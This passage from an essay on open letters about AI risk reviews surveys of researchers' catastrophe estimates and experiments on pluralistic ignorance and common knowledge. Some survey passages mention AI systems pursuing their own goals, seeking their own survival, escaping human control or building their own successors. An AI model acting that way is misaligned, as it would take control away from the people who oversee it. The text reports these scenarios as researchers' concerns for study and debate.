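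The 2022 wave ran from June 12 to August 3, nearly four months before ChatGPT was released. Of the 559 people who answered the question about long-run effects, 48%, or about 270 researchers, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is far more than the "handful of doomers" that Hendrycks said people in the field imagined, though someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster is not really a doomer. AI Impacts published the results the same year, so the concern was on record well before the 2023 statement.

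The 2022 and 2023 waves also provide a rough test of whether the letters persuaded researchers or revealed what they already thought. Both letters, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two waves. If the letters had persuaded many researchers, their estimates of the danger should have risen, but the median stayed the same and the mean fell. Researchers did come to expect machines that outperform people at every task sooner, with their combined forecast for a 50% chance moving from 2060 to 2047.

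This comparison suggests that the letters revealed what people already believed rather than changing their minds, at least among researchers and up to October 2023. But AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals from one survey to the next, and the 2023 wave drew on six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues, so the change in sample probably explains little of the result. The letters could also have raised estimates while something else lowered them.

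### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The NLP Community Metasurvey directly measured second-order beliefs among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers for their opinions on controversial questions and for predictions of how the others would answer (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Comparing the opinions with the predictions shows where there is pluralistic ignorance.

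Several questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. According to IFLScience, 58% of respondents agreed that AGI should be an important concern for the field, and 57% that recent research had brought AGI closer. A larger share, 73%, found it plausible that automation would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution had. Fewer, 36%, agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Comments on that question showed a wide range of interpretations, so some respondents may have had in mind a malfunction that launches weapons rather than an AI pursuing its own goals.

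The respondents badly misjudged one another on a related subject, predicting that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17% did. Researchers who doubted this were a large majority but would have thought the field almost evenly split. Michael and colleagues' abstract also lists mistaken predictions about benchmarks, linguistic structure and interdisciplinary work, but none about AGI or catastrophe, which is weak evidence that researchers were less wrong about each other's views on those.

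The error about scaling was an overestimate, as it was for climate change in four of the eleven countries. One reason to expect powerful AI soon is the belief that today's methods need only more computing power. Someone worried for that reason would have learned from an accurate count that they had fewer allies than they expected.

Another AI Impacts question hints at the penalty for speaking up. In 2022, 59% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, as did 55% in 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. Even so, a researcher who voiced such a concern at work could reasonably have expected some colleagues to attribute it to ignorance. A majority in each year also gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similarly severe,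 so many respondents must have held both views.

### A possible catastrophe that few call their main worry

A survey at University College London seems to contradict all this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests, and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

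The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was less common (3.4%) than hype about AI (5.1%). Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledged that it involved subjective judgment. Answers about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) could reflect concerns similar to existential risk. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%, but the true share is probably lower because some answers fell into more than one category.

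Both results can be accurate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will flood the next election with fake videos. She would answer 5% if asked for the probability of extinction, but if asked what worries her most, she may well say misinformation, which is nearly certain, imminent and easy to picture. If every researcher gave these answers, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that extinction was nobody's main worry.

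AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. In 2023 it asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many respondents chose extreme concern. Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Most called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

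A person's main worry may matter more to the theory of open letters than the probability they assign to extinction, because it probably has more effect on Kuran's integrity cost. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction but worries mainly about misinformation loses little by never mentioning extinction, so her silence can be explained without ridicule or pressure. The researchers most likely to be suppressing a strong conviction are among the few percent whose main worry is extinction, and some of them already speak publicly.

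### How far to trust the numbers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

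Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on long-run effects, whose answers are conditional estimates. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, should put the overall chance from this source at 5%. But the direct questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and their median answers were also 5% or 10%.

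Low response rates are a problem for every survey here. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. UCL's response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 5% of the Metasurvey's target population took part (327 of roughly 6,300 people). Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer AI Impacts, which gets some of its funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

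AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying participants and describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The best evidence against it is that respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so enthusiasts cannot be responsible for the result.

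Some researchers, including Dietterich, did not respond because of their views. AI Impacts informally guesses that such people might make up a tenth of non-respondents and that the effect would be small. A simple calculation supports this. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If a tenth of non-respondents would all have given a lower chance, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share for the whole group would be about 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if such people made up more than about 16% of non-respondents.

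Response rates matter less to an organizer looking for signatories, because a letter depends on the number of concerned people as well as their share. In 2023, about a thousand respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. They outnumber the first signatories of the 2023 statement, and their number would be the same even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the danger absurd.

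A more fundamental objection is that many researchers have no settled probability to report. They can enter a number on a form, but may never have considered it before and may never use it afterwards. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares how people in Silicon Valley exchange such figures to trading baseball cards. The supplement nonetheless describes even a 5% chance of killing everyone as cause for extreme alarm.

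Several of AI Impacts' results support this objection. In 2023, some respondents were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and they gave answers about 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed future years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Respondents also expected the automation of every occupation about 70 years later than the automation of every task, although the two are nearly the same thing.

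Answers to the extinction questions were also slightly inconsistent. The chance that AI causes extinction because humans fail to control it cannot be higher than the chance that AI causes extinction for any reason. Yet the narrower question had the higher median in both years, 10% against 5%. The medians exaggerate the difference, since in 2023 51% of answers to the narrower question were at least 10%, compared with 47% for the broader one. Still, if respondents had firm estimates, the difference should have been in the other direction.

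Respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as the rest of the field, which shows that committed worriers did not produce the 5% median. But it also suggests that 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Someone who cannot remember thinking about an issue has no long-held conviction for a letter to bring into the open. AI Impacts also mentions an experiment by other researchers, who showed respondents examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not.

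### Attitudes to slowing down

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveys beliefs and arguments instead of probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and 111 replied. Accurate quotes from the results could support opposite conclusions, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

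Many of the experts also knew little about the arguments. Field found that 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that better explanation would help people discuss the risks, but the familiarity could be a result of concern, since people who are already worried may read more about the subject. If unfamiliarity does cause the lack of concern, these researchers are not hiding any worry.

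In August and September 2025, Field took part in an interview study of 25 researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The fear, as Field (2026) describes it in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, is that AI systems will design better successors, which will then design even better ones. Researchers at the companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Almost all of the 25 favored measures to make companies more transparent, but they disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on what AI may do. Interviews let people explain their views, but a selected group of 25 cannot show how common a view is in the profession.

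Opinion on the speed of development may have shifted since the first letters. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. In Field's 2025 survey, 42% thought that people should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", and 7% said never. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

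The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so the exact size of the change means little. If the trend is real, though, private opinion changed, which the revelation account does not predict. Researchers could have changed their minds because AI systems became far more capable over those three years, because of what colleagues said, or both.

In 2026 a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk in a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see the group's responses after each one. MIT Sloan reported that the experts saw risks far above the levels society normally tolerates. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they gave five categories more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with realistic precautions over the next five years. "Catastrophic" covered physical,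 financial and social harms such as an authoritarian takeover, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. Later answers may also partly reflect earlier ones, as can happen when people see who has already signed an open letter.

### Officials and the public

Much less is known about what officials privately think. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey. Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. They also leaned toward caution over speed and would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

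This result compares the risk each person sees with the risk they would tolerate, so someone who sees a 2% risk and would tolerate 1% counts the same as someone who sees 30% and would tolerate 20%. It therefore shows how many practitioners find the present risk excessive, but not how large they think it is. In the foreword, Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Reiner, the institute's chief executive, described a gap between what this community believes and what its institutions do. Officials' fear of speaking could contribute to such a gap, but so could slow procurement, rivalry with China or a lack of authority. The respondents' private opinions don't show which of these causes are responsible.

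In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. These are predictions about how others will behave, so an expert who expects governance to fail may still badly want it to succeed.

Ordinary Americans do not appear to be hiding their concern about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly", and eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. In another poll that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that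 AI could destroy humanity (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarized its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Officials who read these polls know that voters are worried, but voters may not realize that other voters are worried, and officials may not realize that their colleagues are. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing actual with perceived support for AI regulation. Climate researchers have made this comparison for climate action many times, and have collected enough data on perceived support for others to test whether language models can predict it, as in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). Climate researchers found that people in the United States greatly underestimate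 support for climate action. The same may not be true of AI, where opinion is less divided by party and people have had less time to form an impression of what others think.

### Hidden opinions and confidential answers

The 2022 surveys showed that concern about AI catastrophe was common before the open letters could have made it respectable. But private answers can reveal preference falsification only when compared with what the same people say publicly. A researcher who estimates a 10% risk on a survey and never mentions it at work may fear ridicule, but she may also find the topic unproductive or have first thought about it while taking the survey.

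The most direct evidence that private and public statements differ comes from insiders. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). One person's account cannot show how common this is.

A survey team could test whether AI researchers understate the danger in public by telling a random half of them that their answers will stay confidential and the other half that their answers will be published under their names. If the second group gave much lower estimates of the danger, the difference would measure how far people adjust their stated views for an audience. Asking both groups to guess the average confidential answer would show whether they also misjudge their colleagues. Some researchers might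 refuse to answer under their names, so the team would have to count refusals too.

A list experiment lets researchers who do not trust a promise of confidentiality answer without revealing their view even to the survey team. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read four unremarkable statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half read the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer's work could lead to human extinction". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40% of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which respondents do. This method would suit employees of AI companies, who have more to lose than academics.

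## Experiments on learning what others think

Confidential surveys can show that people are worried, but not what they would do if they learned that others are worried too. Experimenters have studied this by telling randomly chosen participants what other people know or think, and comparing their behavior with that of the remaining participants. Most of the participants were strangers, students or villagers, and few of the experiments concerned AI. Some experiments tested whether it matters that information is public, and others whether people behave differently after learning that they have misjudged those around them.

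### The messenger and the loudspeaker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, had people play a butcher or a baker in an online market. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns earned the larger profit only if the butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only when the price was high enough. The study included four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

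Sometimes a messenger told one player the price without revealing what the partner knew. In other rounds the player also learned that the partner knew the price, or that the partner knew that the player knew it. In the last condition a loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market. Thomas said in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. Pinker, a co-author, gave slightly more extreme figures in a 2016 lecture. They were about 10%, just under half and about 90%, according to the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

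The rise from 50% to 85% is the best laboratory evidence for the idea behind open letters. Players with shared knowledge already knew that the price of hot dogs was high and that their partner knew it. They learned nothing new about the price when it was announced publicly, yet many more of them took the risk. However, they risked only a little money, and had no colleagues or employer to face if their partner let them down.

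These results leave open whether players reasoned about each other's minds. Coral polyps release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without knowing what other polyps know, and a loudspeaker might likewise trigger an urge to cooperate. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) therefore asked people directly what two characters believed about each other. In one version of a story, neighbors called Edward and Sally saw a car crash while gardening together. In another, Sally's roommate told her about the crash and that Edward had seen it.

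The 60 participants included in the analysis were 88% confident, on average, that Edward knew about a publicly witnessed event. They were still 73% confident in a belief with six layers of "Sally knows that I know". In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. After the public version, 89.5% agreed that an 18-layer belief would be justified, compared with 17.5% after a version in which neither guard could see the other. The samples were small, but the results support Pinker's suggestion that people rely on intuition instead of working through the layers.

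People also see common knowledge where there is none. When the two guards could not see each other, participants should have had no confidence that either knew what the other knew, but their average confidence was between 30% and 36%. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports this error in a coordination game, in three experiments with 802 participants. Players who shared only a few layers of knowledge acted as though they had common knowledge, despite heavy penalties for failing to coordinate.

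Information that people receive privately may therefore make them more willing to speak than the formal models imply. Some researchers who read a survey of their field on their own will assume that everyone else has read it and feel safer speaking up than they should. A few may then do so and discover that their colleagues have never heard of the survey.

### A soap opera in a Mexican village

Arias (2019) compared private and public information outside the laboratory, in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. A local organization and UNESCO produced a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent. Steep slopes kept the sound of the village loudspeaker from reaching some of the houses. Within the loudspeaker's range, Arias invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria, while their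 neighbors could hear the broadcast at home. Outside that range, visitors gave randomly chosen households the program on a CD and hinted that nobody else might be getting one.

Arias then surveyed 340 people from 200 households over the following few days. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than the CD group to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women, and 20 points more likely to say they would intervene if they heard a neighbor beating his wife. They were also much more likely to believe that the community saw such violence as a serious problem (by about 0.65 standard deviations). The CDs had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing, even though both groups heard repeatedly in the script that the citizens of Quialana thought it wrong to beat women. CD listeners had no reason to think that their neighbors had heard this too.

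The comparison has weaknesses. Hills, rather than a lottery, determined which households could hear the loudspeaker, although the two areas were similar on the characteristics Arias checked. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, and those who did could talk about the program afterwards. A letter in a newspaper is also more like the loudspeaker than the meeting. People within range of the broadcast changed their beliefs about as much as those invited to the meeting, but the evidence that they changed their behavior was weaker.

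In one contrary result, people invited to the meeting became more pessimistic, by more than 0.4 standard deviations, about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggested that the program had made public both that people rejected violence and that violence was common. A letter about extinction could similarly make readers more willing to act but less hopeful that action will succeed.

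### Correcting what people believe about their neighbors

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied pluralistic ignorance among married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. They recruited 500 men aged 18 to 35 and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed.

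The researchers showed the true figure to half of the men, chosen at random. Every participant then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 points higher among those who had, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbors' support. Three to five months later, wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (by 10 points, from 6%) and to have had an interview for one (by 5 points, from 1%). The sample was too small to show whether more of them had found work. This is one of the few results that count against the objection that corrections wear off at once.

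Each man saw the figure alone, on his own phone, so he could not know whether the others had seen it. Private information like this would not have been enough in the emperor's court, and it was not enough in Quialana. It probably worked in Riyadh because a husband only needed to expect that his neighbors would not look down on him. He did not need them to act with him, whereas the baker loses money unless the butcher acts on the same day. AI researchers may be in either position. A survey could be enough to encourage a researcher who fears only that colleagues would find the subject silly, but not one who would be safe only if many others spoke too.

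Bursztyn and colleagues interpreted their result as showing that the information revealed existing support rather than changing the men's minds, since most of the men had supported women's work all along. But they did not ask for the men's opinions again after giving them the information. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working outside the home, sign-ups also rose by about 11 percentage points, from about 11%. This group is too small to settle the matter, but some of these men may have changed their minds after learning what others thought. Others may have kept their view but acted against it to keep up with their neighbors.

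Women responded to the same kind of information. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day of conducting telephone interviews from home and better-paid interviewing in shopping malls. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the malls by 15 percentage points, from 18%. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. Misperceptions can thus be specific to one question. AI researchers might underestimate their colleagues' concern about extinction and still judge correctly what those colleagues think of a moratorium.

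Other experiments show that the mechanism works regardless of an opinion's merits. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (*From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2020) offered people in strongly Republican states a small bonus for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration organization. In private, 54% accepted, but only 34% did when they believed a researcher might contact them about their choice. The difference disappeared among people who had just read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, mainly because more of them accepted when they thought they might be contacted. Trump's victory had a similar effect.

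The design resembles the earlier proposal for testing AI researchers. The forecast led people to express a preference they had hidden, without making that preference more common in private. Anyone can use a public signal this way. If a letter can make researchers comfortable expressing fear of extinction, an equally visible sign of contempt for the idea could make others comfortable mocking it.

### Who learns the most from a correction

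The closest evidence on elites comes from research on climate opinion. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2019) reports six surveys in the United States and China, covering the general public, political elites and intellectual elites. All of these groups underestimated support for pro-climate positions, and correcting respondents' estimates increased their support for climate policies. People with expertise or political experience therefore also misjudge each other's views. The eleven-country study, however, found an overestimate in China, so the direction of the error may depend on the exact question.

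Mildenberger and Tingley also found an egocentric bias: people overestimate how much others agree with them. This complicates matters for organizers of open letters, because the privately worried people they hope to embolden may project their worry onto colleagues, and so underestimate their colleagues' worry less than others do. The same pattern appears in the Saudi data, where men who opposed women working underestimated support for it by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 points for men who favored it.

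For *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked a large sample of American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, with a chance that their choice would be carried out. Respondents greatly underestimated how many Americans try to fight global warming and how many think others should. Correcting these estimates raised donations modestly, with the strongest effect among people skeptical about climate change. If AI researchers respond similarly, a letter may do more to sway skeptical readers than to get worried ones to speak up. It would then work partly by persuasion, even if every signatory had been worried for years.

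Bursztyn and Yang's review of dozens of studies on misperceptions found that false beliefs about others usually lean in one direction instead of scattering around the truth, and that people's own opinions strongly predict their guesses about other people's, as in the Saudi and climate data. People also misjudge their own group considerably less than other groups. This means that a letter addressed to fellow researchers has fewer misperceptions to correct. Officials and journalists are outsiders, and may learn more from the signatures about what AI researchers think than the researchers do.

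### When others' support makes people stay home

The most important contrary evidence comes from Hong Kong, where activists held a pro-democracy march every July 1. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, surveyed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology a week before the 2016 march. About 17% planned to go. The students also guessed how many of the others planned to go, and could win money for a good guess. The day before the march, the researchers told two-thirds of the participants the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the participants whether they had gone.

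Students who learned that support was higher than they had thought became less likely to march, the opposite of what threshold models predict.

| Student's earlier guess | Students | Effect of the information on expected turnout of others | Marched without the information | Marched with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 873 | Up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | 361 | Down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

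Cantoni and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of turnout that students expected from others reduced their own chance of going by about half a percentage point. They concluded that models that allow only for safety in numbers, including Kuran's and Granovetter's, are incomplete.

These percentages imply that only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, including one of the 113 who had guessed too high and received no information. The fall among those who had guessed too low is also only marginally significant. But the two groups are separate tests, and both contradict the standard prediction. The usual sources of bias would have pushed the results the other way, since a student told by a researcher that marching is popular has, if anything, a reason to claim to have marched.

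False reports are unlikely to explain the result either. Cantoni and colleagues used list experiments to see which opinions the students concealed. Students were as willing to support independence for Hong Kong when asked directly as when the list hid their individual answers. 22% openly supported using violence to gain political rights, and another 17% appeared to support it secretly. The students were evidently hiding some views, but they seem to have had little reason to lie about attending a peaceful march.

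### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two people's actions complements if each becomes more worthwhile when the other person acts, and substitutes if each becomes less worthwhile. Telephones are complements, since nobody wants to own the only one. Calling an ambulance to an accident is a substitute, since one call is enough. Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence of three reasons why marching in Hong Kong was a substitute:

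- **A shared benefit.** If the march only had to be large enough to show that the movement was alive, a student who expected a large crowd could stay home and lose nothing. Generous students were more likely to march, as one would expect if marching is a service to others.
- **A growing danger.** Students thought that the government was more likely to crack down on a bigger march.
- **A fading distinction.** Marching with a small group shows more commitment than marching with a large one. Students who turned out after learning that the march would be smaller than they had thought had friends with more strongly anti-authoritarian views, whom they may have wanted to impress.

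The bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help when more people are present, is an extreme case of the first reason. An article in Behavioral Scientist explains it through the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts but each would prefer someone else to do it. Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016) add in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* that people should shirk strategically when they think others feel compelled to help. Knowing more about what others know can therefore make people less willing to act.

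Suppose that one volunteer is enough to give each of *N* people a benefit *b*, and that volunteering costs *c*. If everyone follows the same strategy, each person stays out with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). When the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the probability that each person volunteers is 90% in a group of two, 23% in a group of ten and about 2% in a group of a hundred. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 1% in a group of two to nearly 10% in a group of a hundred, even though each person would gain by volunteering alone.

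Organizing an open letter is a task of this kind. One team has to write the text, collect the names and answer reporters, and a hundred worried researchers could each wait for another to do it. Nonprofits with paid staff largely solve this problem. Signing is different because a second signature adds to the first and also protects the first signer.

Whether signatures are complements overall depends on the signer. As a rough model, suppose that a person who signs alone suffers a penalty *R* and has an influence worth *I*, and that both shrink in proportion as the list grows. With *n* other names, the gain from signing is

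*k* + (*I* − *R*) / (*n* + 1)

where *k* stands for whatever does not depend on the other names, such as relief at being honest or the nuisance of angry emails. An unknown engineer might have *k* = 1, *R* = 10 and *I* = 1. She signs only if at least nine other people do, so for her the signatures are complements. A famous professor with tenure might have *R* = 2 and *I* = 10, but a *k* of −0.5 because reporters will call about any letter that includes his name. He signs only if fewer than 15 others do. He then becomes the student who stays home because the march looks big enough.

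The engineer is probably the better model for most potential signatories. Signing takes a minute, so the main reason to leave it to others is to avoid the penalty, which falls as more people sign. An employer can dismiss one critic more easily than four hundred, whereas the Hong Kong students expected a larger crowd to provoke the police. The 17% figure also counted intentions, and only 3% of the students in the study eventually marched. A published signature is a completed act, so other people can rely on it more than on a stated intention when making their own decisions.

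The professor's case still matters for organizers, who should approach famous people while the list is short and those people can see that they are needed, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. Cantoni and colleagues also expect substitution mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some dissent, and complementarity in one-off protests that end in the fall of a dictator or the destruction of the movement. The letters on AI have become more like a long-running movement. Someone who receives a fifth request in three years knows that the cause will survive without them and that another letter will follow.

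Learning that strangers planned to march kept students at home, but this effect may also reverse over time. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a march. These students were more likely to attend again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. The increase was greatest where many students in the same subject and year had also received the incentive. Having marched alongside classmates brought students back, so a letter could have a similar delayed effect if it introduced signatories to each other.

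### Warnings about AI

Experiments on warnings about AI have mostly tested whether the warnings persuade people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms, which remained their greater concern.

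The result counts against AlgorithmWatch's argument about distraction, at least for readers' worries. Politicians have limited time and could still neglect one problem for the other. The result also agrees with Wilson's pilot study that short texts can increase concern. Neither experiment measured what participants believed about other people's concern, so neither shows whether warnings make people feel less alone in their worry.

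Research on climate change suggests that expert agreement may persuade people less than organizers of open letters hope. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Their 10,527 participants corrected their estimates of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation, but their worry rose by only 0.05 standard deviations and their support for public action did not directly increase. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no difference. AI researchers are far less united on extinction than climate scientists are on the causes of warming, so organizers of a letter about AI have a weaker consensus to report.

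An experiment using an actual letter would need three groups. The first would read the one-sentence warning without signatures, the second would read it with the names, and the third would read it with the names and also learn that all their colleagues had received it. Differences between the first two groups would measure the influence of the signatories. If people in the third group were more willing than those in the second to speak under their own names, but no more worried, that would be evidence that common knowledge had an effect.

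### From strangers to a small elite

The theory of open letters applies to ordinary researchers and to a few hundred prominent scientists, executives and officials, many of whom know one another. Acquaintance alone does not prevent pluralistic ignorance. The men in Riyadh knew, on average, 15 of the 29 others in their session, and most still misjudged their views. They did better, though, than respondents to the national survey, 92% of whom underestimated support among men they had mostly never met. In another Saudi survey, misperceptions were very small among men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives, and very large among men who rarely did. Leading AI scientists have argued about extinction in public since at least 2023, so they may have little left to learn about each other's views. Middle-ranking officials who have never raised the subject at work are a more promising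 audience for an open letter.

Members of an elite also face penalties that no experimenter could impose. The bakers were anonymous, and the Saudi researchers made sure that nobody could link a man's answers to his name, but a laboratory director who signs a letter will deal with the same investors, regulators and rivals for years. Only a few specific people's views matter to such a director. Cantoni and colleagues told students about the plans of their fellow participants in general, and assumed that the students already knew whether their close friends would march. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone learns that a particular friend or competitor is ready to act.

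Individuals also matter more than averages in a small group. An effect of 9 percentage points means dozens of additional sign-ups among 500 husbands, but less than one among ten chief executives, and the outcome may depend entirely on which executive responds. A better design cannot solve this, because there are too few heads of frontier AI companies to divide into treatment and control groups.

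## Letters by scientists and public figures, 2023 to 2025

Many chief executives and famous scientists have signed open letters about AI or conspicuously declined to. Four letters published between March 2023 and October 2025 differed in their requests and signatories. Each is useful in the way a medical case report is, as a detailed record of a single event without a comparison group.

### The pause letter

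The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's newest model at the time) for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The rest of its nearly 600 words covered propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, new regulators, watermarks, legal liability and public funding for safety research.

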